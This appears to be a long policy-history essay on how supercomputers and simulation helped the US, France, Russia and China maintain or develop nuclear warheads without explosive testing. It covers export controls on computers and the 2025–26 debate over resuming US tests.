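The laboratories reached a petaflop early, in 2008, with the Roadrunner machine at Los Alamos. The Defense Science Board was already asking for at least a hundred times more computing power, because it expected future warheads to differ more from the ones the laboratories had tested.

Livermore's El Capitan, at 1.8 exaflops, is about 1,800 times faster than the computer JASON had asked for. At the same efficiency, it could finish Livermore's two-week W80 run within about two hours. The Next Platform's *Nuclear Weapons Drove Supercomputing, And May Now Drive It Into The Clouds* put El Capitan's expected cost at $600 million.

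The codes have also become more predictive. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Management* (SLDinfo, 2012) reported that Livermore scientists had explained a long-standing puzzle about the energy balance inside warheads, which removed the need for one "fudge factor". Specialists at the discussion it covered agreed that the United States knew far more about its warheads than it had when it was testing them.

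Still, larger machines are becoming less useful for the hardest problems. The Next Platform quotes the National Academies' 2023 report on this. Making a three-dimensional simulation of exploding high explosive ten times finer takes about 1,000 times the memory. Even on a machine 1,000 times larger, the run takes ten times as long, because the code has to take ten times as many steps, one after another. A calculation that now lasts several weeks would last a year or more. Spreading the same problem over more processors helps only up to a point, because the processors end up waiting for data from one another.

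### Warheads certified without their own explosive test

The American laboratories have certified many changes to warheads since 1992. After the Rocky Flats factory stopped making pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, Los Alamos began making them with new processes and materials, and had to show that they would perform like the old ones. The table lists the main warheads that the United States and France have built or planned without exploding the final version.

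| Warhead | How closely it follows a tested design | Status |
|---|---|---|
| B61-12 and B61-13 bombs (US) | Reuse nuclear parts from older B61 bombs | B61-12 finished; first B61-13 built in 2025 |
| W88 Alt 370 (US) | Same nuclear design, with new arming and firing parts and fresh conventional explosive | Last unit built in December 2025 |
| Reliable Replacement Warhead (US) | New design drawing on past tests | Cancelled in 2009 |
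| W87-1 (US) | Based on the tested W87, with newly made pits | Planned for the 2030s |
| W93 (US) | Key nuclear parts based on tested and deployed designs | Planned for the 2030s |
| TNA (France) | Based on a concept proven in the 1995–96 tests | In service since 2009 |
| TNO (France) | Based on the same concept | In service since about 2016 |

The work on the bombs and the W88 shows that simulation and experiments are enough to support careful refurbishment. Because engineers kept the tested nuclear designs, the work is not evidence that a laboratory can design a new warhead.

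The Reliable Replacement Warhead would have been a harder trial. The project aimed to replace old warheads with sturdier ones that did the same military job, and to certify them without a nuclear test. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, said in 2007 that it had chosen Livermore's design in the first competition mainly because it was more confident of certifying it without a test. JASON reviewed the plan that year and found that certification was not yet assured. Congress withheld the money and the Obama administration ended the project, so nobody found out whether the laboratories could have certified the new warhead without a test.

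The W87-1, for a new land-based missile, and the W93, for submarines, are the American warheads closest to a new design. The government has promised to keep both close to designs it has tested. The laboratories have not yet certified either one for service, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts worry new designs could "result in demands to resume explosive testing". Certifying the W87-1 with its new pits would go further than the laboratories' work on the bombs, though it would still start from a tested design.

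### France's last tests and its new warheads

Unlike the United States, France has put two new types of warhead into service since it stopped testing. It prepared for this while it still had a test site. In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac ended a three-year pause in testing and announced a last series in the Pacific. France carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996.

The series completed the development of the TN 75, a warhead for submarine missiles, and gave scientists measurements for improving their codes. It also proved a "robust" warhead concept, meaning one whose performance changes little if a part or a material differs slightly from the original. French designers gave up some performance to get a device they could rely on without testing it again.

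France then dismantled its test site and set up a simulation programme much like the American one. It built a large laser near Bordeaux and an X-ray facility, now shared with Britain, for studying mock warheads. Its atomic energy commission, the CEA, bought a series of supercomputers named TERA. The first, a 5-teraflop machine, was installed in 2001. It was almost certainly the French computer of about 5 million MTOPS that Dan Hoydysh had mentioned to American senators. Its successor, TERA-10, had a peak of about 60 teraflops and was in use when the TNA, a warhead for aircraft missiles, entered service in 2009. The TNO later entered service on submarines.

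The TNA is the best evidence for the view that simulation can support a new warhead. It was developed with computers that were slow by today's standards, such as TERA-10, which is about 30,000 times slower than El Capitan. But after more than 200 tests, French designers had exploded a device based on the same concept, with the later simulations in mind. That gave them good test data, which reduce the need for computing, according to the Energy Department's 1998 estimates. Only the French government has seen the evidence that the two warheads would work.

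### What the computers contributed

Inspectors find most of the defects in American warheads. Schwitters and colleagues said that investigating a defect did not usually require the largest amounts of computing, although this depended on the defect. For studies of accidents such as fires and drops, they often preferred experiments to calculations. Experiments also settled much of the worry about plutonium aging. Scientists measured old samples and others whose aging they had accelerated, and JASON agreed in 2006 that most types of pit should last at least a century.

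Computing helped most in deciding what the inspectors' findings meant. The Defense Science Board said simulation had been central to judging whether a problem called for a major and expensive refurbishment. Much of its value therefore came from helping the government avoid unnecessary repairs. Simulation also let scientists learn more from old tests, whose instruments had recorded only a small part of what happened.

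The board went further and said that computing had taken over the "integrating role" of nuclear tests, because it was the only place where every part of the programme came together. That accurately describes how the laboratories organise their work, but a simulated explosion is weaker evidence than a real one, for the reason JASON gave.

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson writes in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* that senior managers at Livermore and Los Alamos told him the stockpile's reliability ultimately depends on the judgement of weapons scientists. They valued stewardship as a way to build and test that judgement, as nuclear explosions once did.

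### Independent reviews and critics

In 2002, a National Academies committee concluded that the United States could maintain confidence in its existing warheads under the test ban if it paid for the work. The committee did not expect stewardship to let the laboratories certify new nuclear designs without testing, unless the country accepted much less confidence in them or went back to simpler designs. In 2012, a second National Academies committee found that the technical capabilities for maintaining the stockpile were better than the first had expected.

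The 2012 committee reasoned similarly about Russia and China. It thought they were unlikely to deploy new types of strategic warhead outside their test experience without several tests in the kiloton range. Both committees thus distinguished between maintaining old warheads and designing new ones, and the record since 2012 gives little reason to disagree. France's robust warheads also fit this view, since designers first proved the concept in nuclear tests.

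Some weapons scientists doubted that the old warheads needed so much computing. Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, wrote in a 1987 report for Congress that the existing warheads were robust enough for the United States to rely on rebuilt ones without test explosions. Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, also trusted inspection and making new parts to the original specification. Scientists don't need to calculate how a changed part would behave if the factory copies the tested part closely enough.

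Their approach needs far less simulation, but it depends on factories being able to repeat old processes. Rocky Flats shows how that can fail. When a factory closes or a material is no longer available, engineers have to use something slightly different and work out whether the difference matters. Fast computers make such changes easier to accept, so a government that keeps its factories running has less use for fast computers.

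Others objected to the programme's size and side effects. *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 1999, called for cuts to projects it considered poorly justified and likely to provoke another arms race. Paine and McKinzie, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, worried about the spread of weapons knowledge in *Does the U.S. Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship Program Pose a Proliferation Threat?* (2014), a longer version of their 1998 journal article. The Energy Department was paying American universities to develop large simulations in the open and supporting unclassified fusion research, which they feared would teach people elsewhere much of the science behind thermonuclear weapons.

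The university projects could not have given a foreign laboratory the weapons codes and test data it most lacked, because they did not involve either. They did train people in the methods. If Paine and McKinzie were right about the danger, limiting computer exports would not have addressed it, because knowledge can spread without a computer being exported.

### The argument over resuming tests since 2025

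At the end of October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons again. Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon said he expected tests of "the other parts of a nuclear weapon" and no nuclear explosions. Two retired officials, Mark Goodman and Monte Mallin, noted in The Foreign Service Journal that the laboratories had completed their latest annual certification on 22 September.

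The officials responsible for the warheads have not asked for explosive tests. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, endorsed the latest certification before the Senate in 2026, Landay reported in *Commander heading US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, Wright told senators that May that the laboratory directors and Strategic Command had again certified the stockpile as reliable, but that the president might want a test for "other reasons". NNSA administrator Brandon Williams said his staff carried out more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year. He had earlier acknowledged that this work relies on data from Cold War explosions, according to the Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*.

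These certifications are judgements by experts who run the programme they are assessing, and the United States has not checked them with a nuclear explosion since 1992. But the laboratories would gain money and work from new tests, so they have little obvious reason to hide a need for testing.

Some experts maintain that only an explosion can prove that an old warhead works, but supporters of testing mostly give other reasons. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, argued in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons to stay ahead of Russia and China. In August 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing for American ones (Salem 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*).

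US policy is to be ready within 36 months to explode a warhead from the stockpile with limited instruments. Such a test could show that one warhead worked, but it would probably give the laboratories few measurements for improving their codes. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) was still using conventional explosive for at least one kind of experiment on 30 September 2026, when it set off a chemical charge underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions, according to NNSA (2026).

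Opponents of testing argue that it would help Russia and China more than the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, made this case in November 2025. He said that both countries were at a disadvantage because they had tested less and had much poorer computational tools, and that new tests would let them catch up. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, gave similar reasons in *Statement from NTI CEO Ernest J. Moniz on President Trump’s Remarks* and also cited the two countries' weaker experimental facilities.

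Hecker and Moniz think Russia and China would still learn a great deal from exploding a warhead, although a Chinese machine now leads the world supercomputer ranking. The fear in the 1990s was almost the reverse, that fast computers would let both countries do without tests. Hecker and Moniz's argument is much stronger for China than for Russia, which inherited the Soviet test records.

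## What computing did for Russia's warheads

Russia entered the test ban with the records of 715 Soviet explosions, experienced designers and working warhead factories, but it could not build computers as fast as America's. Its atomic energy ministry tried hard to buy faster ones. The arsenal seems to have depended very little on fast computers, because Russia dealt with ageing mainly by rebuilding its warheads every 10 to 15 years. Faster computers probably made Russian designers more confident in those warheads, but there is little public evidence that they led to new designs.

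### The Energy Department's verdict

According to GAO, the US Energy Department expected in a 1998 study that faster computers would give Russia more confidence in its stockpile but otherwise help little, because Russia had "robust nuclear testing experience".

The department's estimates of the computing speed needed for work on thoroughly tested weapons, 200 to 10,000 MTOPS, support the same conclusion. Johnson (1996), in *Nuclear Weapons*, told Congress that Russia's weapons laboratories probably had no computer above about 3,500 MTOPS, since no American or Japanese company was known to have sold them one. With a machine near that speed, they could already have done much of this work. But the following April, Johnson said their true capability might have been considerably lower.

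Calculations can give a government more confidence in a warhead without making the warhead better. That confidence is still useful, since the government may then keep a warhead it would otherwise rebuild, or forgo a test its designers want. Russian confidence in existing warheads was less of a threat to the United States than a new Russian design would have been. It arguably benefited the United States, since Russia had less reason to break the test ban if it trusted its arsenal.

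American officials were willing to help Russia with safety, which meant ensuring that a warhead would not explode by accident, but they refused to help it check reliability, which meant whether a warhead would explode with its intended force. If Russia had been sold computers for safety work, it would have been hard to limit them to that use.

### What Mikhailov asked for

From the autumn of 1995, the American manufacturers Convex and IBM applied for licences to sell computers to Russia's two main weapons design laboratories, Arzamas-16 (now Sarov) and Chelyabinsk-70 (now Snezhinsk). The stated uses were civilian, such as modelling pollution. The fastest machine they applied to sell ran at 4,564 MTOPS, according to the Wisconsin Project.

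In the early summer of 1996 Viktor Mikhailov, the minister of atomic energy, wrote to the American energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary. He complained about the export limits and asked to discuss a much larger machine, the Convex SPP 2000. When the Americans asked what he wanted it for, he answered in a letter of 9 September that it would "confirm the reliability" of Russia's arsenal, while the smaller machines would do civilian work. In October the Clinton administration declined to approve any of the sales.

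Johnson gave Congress two ratings for the SPP 2000, about 34,500 MTOPS in September 1996 and 22,275 the following April. He got the first by applying a rule of thumb to the manufacturer's speed figure. By these ratings, the machine was six to ten times as fast as the best computer the Russian laboratories were likely to have. With that extra speed, the laboratories could make the cells in a three-dimensional calculation 1.6 to 1.8 times narrower, or do six to ten times as many runs.

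The ministry then obtained four Silicon Graphics servers and an IBM system without American licences, officially to maintain the stockpile. Johnson estimated that the machines could reach about 14,000 MTOPS if the Russians combined them.

Mikhailov's behaviour, which is better evidence than his boasts, indicates that his ministry thought it lacked computing power. He admitted a weapons purpose for the SPP 2000 although a civilian explanation was available, which made all the sales harder to approve. The ministry also paid $7 million for the IBM system, according to Diamond, at a time when Russia's weapons laboratories were short of money. By 2000 its whole defence programme reportedly had a budget of $200 million.

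How much computing power Russia needed is less clear. Mikhailov said he expected to buy American machines capable of 100 billion operations a second in 1997, according to Milhollin. That is roughly ten times the most that the Energy Department thought necessary for thoroughly tested warheads. He may have wanted to keep up with the United States, which was ordering far faster machines for its stockpile. He had also written in a book that he opposed a unilateral end to Russian testing, according to a review preserved by the Federation of American Scientists, so he had reason to stress what Russia would lose under the ban.

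Mikhailov's request also does not show that computers mattered more than test data. He already had the test data, and he asked for computers that Russian industry could not supply.

### Weak machines and good mathematics

Soviet weapons scientists had long worked with poor computers. Goodman, Levin and colleagues explain in *High-Performance Computing* (1994) how Soviet users in general coped. Ivan Sofronov, head of computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, was one of the five co-authors.

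Soviet factories could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, while Western chips had over a million. The government forbade computer designers to use Western components. Designers tried to make up for slow chips by linking many processors together, and users worked hard to improve their models, algorithms and software.

An efficient algorithm can make up for a much slower computer. If a method gives the same accuracy with cells twice as wide, a two-dimensional calculation takes an eighth of the work and a three-dimensional one a sixteenth. A laboratory with such a method could match a rival whose computer was about ten times faster. This example is hypothetical, but savings of that size would have offset much of the gap between Russian computers and the machine Mikhailov requested.

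The Russian co-authors believed that these efforts had been "very successful for high-priority applications". The chapter does not describe any work on warheads, but weapons design was certainly a high priority, and Sofronov was well placed to judge. The Russians also had a reason to praise their methods, since the chapter proposed that they contribute them to joint projects and get access to Western machines. Little about the methods had been published in the West, so outsiders could hardly check the claim.

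Soviet computers were also better than one would expect from their chips. The El'brus 2, which went into series production in 1985, had up to ten processors and could run 125 million instructions a second. That is close to the roughly 110 million operations a second that a typical large American calculation needed in the last years of testing. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, and the El'brus would rarely have reached its full speed. But a Soviet laboratory with such a machine could have done roughly the same kind of two-dimensional work as the Americans if its staff were willing to wait longer.

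Oleg Bukharin, a researcher at Princeton University, adds in *Downsizing Russia's Nuclear Warhead Production Infrastructure* (2001) that Russian laboratories relied more than American ones on analytical models, which are simplified equations that scientists can solve with little computing. The Russian laboratories also had far more staff. Bukharin drew much of his account from the Russian nuclear industry's newspapers.

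A faster machine would still have helped these scientists, though perhaps not at once, because programs written for Soviet computers had to be adapted to American parallel ones. Sofronov and his co-authors outlined a joint project that would train the Russian team at a Western university before moving any programs. They also hoped that better machines would persuade Russian computational scientists to stay in the country. Keeping them may have mattered as much as the extra speed to a laboratory that was losing staff.

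### Russian computers after 1996

Russia made little progress in building its own high-performance computers during the 1990s. An Energy Department official told GAO in 1998 that Russia had never built one faster than 2,000 MTOPS, and observers put the country 3 to 10 years behind the West. Its computer makers had tried for three decades to develop machines that would sell, but they were short of money and customers.

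The laboratories could also get more speed by linking smaller computers. Livermore officials told Johnson in 1996 that the Russians were able to build a system of more than 3,500 MTOPS this way, but the officials did not know whether anyone had done so. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs in 1997 that Russia's ability to buy ordinary chips and connect them mattered more than whether it could design a supercomputer.

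The 1996 refusal became less important over time. By January 2001 the American limit for Russia was 85,000 MTOPS, well above either rating of the SPP 2000, though an exporter still needed a licence if it knew the buyer would use the machine for nuclear weapons. By 2004 two to six new desktop computers had the same combined rating as the SPP 2000, and Russia could have divided separate two-dimensional runs among them. The refusal probably delayed that kind of work by a few years at most.

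Much less is publicly known about the later machines at Sarov and Snezhinsk. According to Bukharin, both laboratories had computer centres around 2000 that could write and run large weapons codes, and the government had begun to give them limited funds for equipment. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reported that Russia was still upgrading its research facilities under a programme similar to American stockpile stewardship. In 2025, Siegfried Hecker said that Russia's computational tools were still much poorer than America's. If so, Russia has kept a large arsenal in service for more than three decades without closing the gap.

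### Rebuilding warheads instead of predicting their ageing

American laboratories needed much of their computing power to work out how ageing warheads would behave. Russia largely avoided this problem by replacing its warheads before they grew old. The table gives Bukharin's comparison of the two programmes around 2000.

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Expected life of a warhead | Perhaps 25 years | 10 to 15 years |
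| Response to ageing | Inspect warheads and replace parts as they age | Rebuild whole warheads before ageing causes trouble |
| Main reliance | Computing and advanced technology | Large workforce, with more use of analytical models |
| People in the weapons programme | 25,000 | 75,000 |

Russia was already refurbishing and replacing its warheads regularly before the test ban. According to Bukharin's *A Breakdown of Breakout*, the explosives and nuclear parts in Russian warheads deteriorated faster than those in American ones, partly because of how the factories made them. After three years on a missile or other delivery system, a warhead reportedly went back to a factory for refurbishment. Bukharin roughly estimated that in the late 1980s the factories might have received 10,000 warheads a year and built 4,000 new ones to replace those they retired, though he thought the real figures could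 have been considerably lower.

Bukharin quoted two Pentagon officials, Harold Smith and Richard Soll, who doubted that Russia had relied on explosive tests as much as the United States had to stay confident in its stockpile. They believed that Russia used "conservative warhead designs" with generous amounts of nuclear material and explosive. Bukharin suspected that they exaggerated the amount of plutonium, but he agreed that the designs were simpler. He concluded that rebuilding its warheads on time and conducting non-nuclear experiments would give Russia adequate assurance that the warheads were safe and reliable.

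This method needs less computing because designers have much less to predict about a 12-year-old warhead than about a 40-year-old one. But factories must copy the tested design faithfully. If warheads last no more than 15 years, Russia has by now rebuilt or replaced every one it had when the Soviet Union last tested, and it has not declared a test of any of the copies. A small change in manufacturing could therefore matter as much as ageing does in an American warhead.

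At least one such change was unavoidable, because Russia stopped using newly produced plutonium in weapons in 1994. Its factories could no longer renew old parts the way they probably had before, and engineers would have had to judge whether the new parts were close enough to the old ones. Calculation helps with this, as Los Alamos found when it began making plutonium cores by new processes.

Computing could also reduce the number of warheads Russia has to rebuild each year. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia has about 4,400 warheads for its nuclear forces. If they last 10 to 15 years, the factories have to rebuild about 290 to 440 a year. Around 2000, Russian specialists were reportedly working towards a life of 25 years, which would reduce the number to about 180. To extend the life safely, designers have to predict ageing further ahead, so they need better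 experiments and probably more simulation. It is unknown whether Russia has achieved the longer life. Faster computers could have saved Russia factory work in the 1990s, but its warheads did not depend on them.

### Experiments and accusations of secret tests

Russia also ran subcritical experiments, which gave its programmers new data on how nuclear materials behave under shock but could not show how a whole warhead would explode. Around 2000, teams from the two laboratories were carrying out about five a year at the Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya, some of them to study safety, according to Bukharin. The United States has averaged about one a year since 1992.

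The laboratories also experiment with conventional explosives. *Nuklearpolitik in Russland* (Clasen, 2026) cites Russian authorities as saying that an accident occurred during such work at Sarov in December 2026. The Kremlin said little about it.

American officials have suspected for decades that some Russian experiments release nuclear energy. In August 1997 a Pentagon official said that a seismic event "with explosive characteristics" had occurred near Novaya Zemlya (Kudrik, 1997). Russia's atomic energy ministry replied that it was observing the test ban. Specialists later concluded that the event was not a nuclear test.

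The more persistent dispute concerns much smaller explosions. According to the National Research Council, it was unclear in 2012 whether Russia thought the treaty allowed hydronuclear tests, which release nuclear energy equivalent to up to about 100 kilograms of TNT. Russian spokesmen described their work on Novaya Zemlya as hydrodynamic, meaning that it released no nuclear energy. Outsiders had no access to the site, so they had no physical means of checking this.

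If Russia has carried out secret tests at very low yield, as Washington now alleges and Moscow denies, its designers could have used the results to correct their codes for the first moments of an explosion. They could not have secretly tested a complete thermonuclear warhead at or near full power. The first National Academies committee concluded in 2002 that, with a working monitoring network, no state could be confident of hiding an explosion larger than one or two kilotons. The committee thought Russia could learn something useful from smaller tests, but that these would add little to the threat Russia already posed.

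### New missiles and new warheads

Mikhailov predicted that a "fourth generation" of nuclear weapons could arrive by 2000 if military research continued, according to The Moscow Times' *New Generation of Arms*. But in March 2000, more than three years after Chelyabinsk-70 received the Silicon Graphics servers, its scientific director, Evgeniy Avrorin, told a conference at Princeton that the laboratory was doing no work on new warhead designs.

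Avrorin may have played down the weapons work, because the conference was about helping Russia shrink its nuclear complex. But Bukharin also found that the government had no money for any major warhead development. Faster computers could not have solved that problem. At Arzamas-16, however, scientists were still using simulations to develop new warheads in 1996, according to a Russian news agency report cited by the Wisconsin Project.

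Russia has since replaced most of its missiles and other delivery systems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, the systems President Vladimir Putin announced in 2018 included a heavy intercontinental missile and a hypersonic glide vehicle, which entered service in late 2019. A new missile does not necessarily carry a new nuclear design, because engineers can put a tested device into a new casing. Soviet designers left many tested devices. In 1976 alone the laboratories had 14 research projects and 24 engineering projects under way.

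In 2009, a commission set up by Congress referred to Russia's "new warhead designs". The National Research Council quoted the phrase without identifying the designs or saying how far they departed from Soviet ones. It judged that the nuclear powers could probably modify their warheads within the range of designs they had tested. Russia had tested a very wide range, so its engineers could probably change a good deal before they had to rely on simulation alone.

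Computing probably helped Russia's weapons laboratories fit tested devices to new missiles and check the effects of manufacturing changes. The American machines may have sped up this work in the late 1990s, though lack of money limited how much of it the laboratories could do. Those machines were long obsolete by the time most of the new missiles entered service, so any contribution from computing by then came from later computers. No public evidence shows that Russia has deployed a warhead it could not have built without these computers.

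## What computing did for China's warheads

Computers probably helped China turn devices it had already exploded into finished weapons, but no public evidence traces a change in a Chinese warhead to a computer. Faster computers should have mattered most to China, because it had tested little, had only just tested its newest warheads when the ban arrived, and its own computers were slow. Today it builds some of the fastest computers in the world and, by American estimates, has about three times as many warheads as in 2019, but its modern designs seem to come from explosive tests that ended in July 1996.

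### The forecast of 1998

According to GAO, the US Energy Department concluded in June 1998 that high-performance computers would have "the greatest potential impact on the Chinese nuclear program", particularly under a complete test ban. The department was comparing China with countries such as Russia, India and Pakistan. GAO's account of this forecast includes no estimate of how large the effect would be.

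The forecast makes sense because China had enough test data to start from and many questions left to answer.

China's own computers were modest. GAO reported in 1998 that China had used American technology to build two series of high-performance computers, Galaxy and Dawning, and that each was believed to have started at about 2,500 MTOPS. China claimed 13,000 MTOPS for the newest Galaxy, a figure American officials had not confirmed. Christopher Cox's House Select Committee put the Galaxy series at 10,000 MTOPS and thought that Chinese software lagged further behind the rest of the world than Chinese hardware did.

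Even a computer rated at 2,500 MTOPS was useful. Its speed was in the middle of the range that the Energy Department thought China needed for weapons of intermediate difficulty, but it was far too slow to model an advanced weapon in three dimensions.

### What Chinese designers asked for in 1986

Slow computers did not hold China back at first. It tested a hydrogen device in December 1966, two years and two months after its first atomic bomb, a shorter gap than any of the other four powers had, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Making warheads small enough for modern missiles took much longer.

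Ray (2015), in *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"*, reconstructs this work from the scientists' biographies and memoirs. By the mid-1970s the Ninth Academy, China's nuclear weapons laboratory, was struggling to shrink its warheads. In 1976 its designers found errors in their calculations for a new first stage. The next year they also received orders to develop a neutron bomb, a small weapon that kills mainly by radiation. Some objected that this would delay the smaller warheads, so the designers looked for physics the two projects shared and studied that first.

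A test in December 1984 showed that the principles worked. China then stopped testing for 30 months, while the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for a test ban. In 1986 Deng Jiaxian, a former director of the academy who was dying of cancer, called his colleagues Yu Min and Hu Side to his hospital bed. Together they wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee, warning that the other nuclear powers might soon no longer need tests and agree to ban them. They asked for faster testing so that China could finish a small warhead before a ban. They sent the letter through personal contacts instead of the usual channels. The Central Committee agreed and provided the money.

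The three men asked for nuclear tests when their computers were far slower than American ones. Yu Min reported that same year that a decade of research had not produced a finished weapon. They evidently did not believe that calculation could close the gap. But a treaty threatened only their tests, and they could keep improving their computers after it took effect. The appeal is therefore good evidence that they thought tests were indispensable, but weaker evidence that they thought computers were unimportant.

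Ray's sources are also biased. Most of the biographies appeared after 1999, the year the House Select Committee accused China of stealing American designs, and they all emphasise self-reliance. The biographers had little reason to credit foreign computers.

Tests remained scarce even after the appeal succeeded. Xue Bencheng, a chief engineer of the programme, recalled that money for testing was hard to get. By Ray's numbering, China carried out 32 tests in the twenty years to 1984, about 1.6 a year. It carried out 13 between June 1987 and July 1996, about 1.4 a year. To save money, the scientists gave each test a few limited aims and prepared it carefully.

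### The last test series

Eleven of those 13 tests took place between 1990 and 1996. In *Chinese Nuclear Testing and Warhead Development*, a study for Congress, Medalia (1997) inferred their likely purpose from their size and location. The smaller tests became more powerful after 1992. China also moved most of its testing from tunnels to vertical shafts. Three of its four underground tests up to 1979 took place in the tunnel area, but only two of nine tests in the 1990s did. The United States had mainly used shafts to develop weapons and tunnels to study how explosions affect equipment. Medalia concluded that China was developing light warheads for new missiles.

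A group of American test ban supporters met Chinese weapons scientists in Beijing in June 1993, while the series was under way. According to the Natural Resources Defense Council's *The Comprehensive Test Ban*, their host was the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, which had about 700 researchers. Its director described work on fluid problems in one and two dimensions. If that description was complete, the Chinese were doing the same kinds of calculation that American designers had relied on before 1992.

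One Chinese participant asked whether computer modelling would let the United States guarantee its weapons without further tests. The Americans answered that modelling and old test data would be enough to maintain existing weapons, but that people disagreed about how much these could help in developing new ones. Another Chinese participant expected confidence in warheads to decline over time under a ban. The Chinese side said it needed only a few more tests, for work on explosives that are harder to set off by accident. China had carried out 38 tests by then and later carried out seven more.

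The US government presented simulation to China as a substitute for testing. In October 1994 the US defense secretary, William Perry, said in Beijing that he had discussed simulation techniques with Chinese officials as a way of "eliminating the need for testing", and that the two countries might exchange information about them. A senior Chinese diplomat said his government was interested but worried that countries without nuclear weapons would object, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Plans 'a Few More' Nuclear Tests* (1994). China tested four more times before it stopped. Less than three years after Perry's visit, senators were denouncing computer sales because they might help China replace testing with simulation, as he had proposed.

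Hui Zhang's *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (2025) is the fullest account of what the tests achieved. Zhang, a Harvard physicist who trained in Beijing, used new Chinese sources to work out the purpose of every test. He counts 46, one more than the usual total. In *Development of China's Nuclear Warhead Miniaturization and Its Strategic Implications* (2025), he concludes that China can make smaller and lighter warheads than outsiders had generally thought, and can therefore put more of them on one missile.

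Schneider (2026) writes in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability* that Zhang's book describes two advanced warheads China had developed and tested by 1996, one for the DF-31 missile and one for the DF-41. If Zhang is right, China had tested the warheads behind its modern arsenal before it signed the test ban.

The United States relaxed its export rules in January 1996, and companies sent China 23 American computers under the new rules that year. China held its last test in July, so these computers can hardly have shaped the designs already at the test site, although they could have helped with later work.

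Schneider also cites Zhang as writing that China was developing another warhead that would combine features of the two it had tested. Simulation would matter more for this warhead, because designers would know how each part had behaved in tests but would have to calculate how the parts behaved together. It is not publicly known whether China completed the warhead without a test explosion.

### Six hundred American computers

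The House Select Committee calculated that China might have received 603 American high-performance computers since 1996. The total combines four groups.

| Group | Computers |
|---|---|
| Exported without a licence in 1996 | 23 |
| Exported without a licence in 1997 | 123 |
| Planned for export without a licence, January to September 1998 | 434 |
| Approved under licence, 1994 to 1998 | 23 |
| Total | 603 |

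Nearly three quarters of these machines were planned sales, and the licences go back to 1994, so the number that arrived after 1996 was probably lower. Sales then continued to rise. GAO found that the government had approved 1,924 computers and upgrades for China between November 1997 and August 1999. The committee had already counted some of these, and exporters did not always use their approvals.

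About 77 per cent of the machines in the committee's count were rated below 4,000 MTOPS, less than 1.6 times the speed of the computers China was already building. The 1,924 machines in GAO's count averaged 3,611 MTOPS. The fastest was rated at 24,750 MTOPS, about ten times the speed China was confirmed to have reached.

The approved machines had a combined rating of almost 7 million MTOPS. That is seven times what the committee thought a complete three-dimensional warhead model required, but nobody could have run such a model on them. Suppose a laboratory divides a grid of 100 million cells among 1,000 computers. Each computer gets a cube of 100,000 cells, about one in eight of which lies on a face. It cannot update those cells until neighbouring computers send their latest values. All 1,000 computers must exchange data this way at each of perhaps 10,000 time steps, and they must wait for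 the slowest one each time. Tracking neutrons adds far more data to each exchange.

Computers in one room with fast connections can work as one computer to some extent, but machines that belonged to hundreds of separate companies, universities and ministries could not have done so.

A weapons laboratory could still have distributed separate two-dimensional simulations among a few American computers. If those computers helped Chinese designers in the late 1990s, this is probably how. It would have suited the designers' task of adapting warheads they had just tested to particular missiles.

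However, the public evidence does not place any of the 603 machines in the Ninth Academy. GAO found that 48 of the 1,924 approvals, or 2.5 per cent, had needed a licence because the buyer or the intended use might be sensitive. That share is a poor measure of military use because it depends on an exporter or an official recognising the customer. The US and Chinese governments agreed in June 1998 on visits to check exported computers in China, but by that November the Commerce Department had completed only one.

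In the best-documented diversion, a Hong Kong dealer sold a Sun Microsystems computer to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in December 1996. Before delivery, the machine passed to a new buyer, supposedly a college in Changsha. When American officials enquired, China's trade ministry told them that the college did not exist. The real buyer was a company belonging to the commission that ran China's defence research, including its nuclear weapons laboratory. The computer went back to the United States in November 1997, about eight months after it had arrived. The House Select Committee's account does not mention any weapons calculations on it.

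The committee also described an earlier case, in which a Texas company illegally exported computers to a Chinese nuclear equipment factory in 1992. The company pleaded guilty in 1996. Such a factory may serve power stations, weapons or both, and its computers may have had nothing to do with warhead design.

### Theft as another explanation

If stolen American designs account for China's progress, computers contributed less to it. The House Select Committee believed that China had stolen information on several American warheads and might also have acquired weapons codes. China's government replied in 1999 that it had mastered the neutron bomb and smaller warheads on its own.

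Analysts still disagree about how much espionage helped China develop its warheads. Schneider, who favours renewed American testing, thinks the two warheads Zhang describes may be Chinese versions of the American W-76 and W-88. Zhang compares them with the same American warheads but largely denies that China benefited significantly from espionage. Ray shows that Chinese work on smaller warheads was well under way in the 1970s, so theft is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though stolen information could still have helped later.

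Where the designs came from matters less than the fact that China tested them, because its designers could then calibrate their codes against the results. Stolen codes would have made Chinese computers more useful, so an outsider who saw China improve a warhead could not easily tell how much of the improvement came from the stolen codes and how much from the computers.

### Chinese supercomputers and American blacklists

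China soon had much faster machines than those disputed in the 1990s. In November 2010 its Tianhe-1A ranked first among the world's supercomputers at about 2.6 petaflops, more than JASON had expected the largest American stockpile calculations to need by 2013. The National University of Defense Technology, a military university in Changsha, built Tianhe-1A with American processors. Tianhe-1A's successor, Tianhe-2, led the ranking from 2013 and was about thirteen times as fast.

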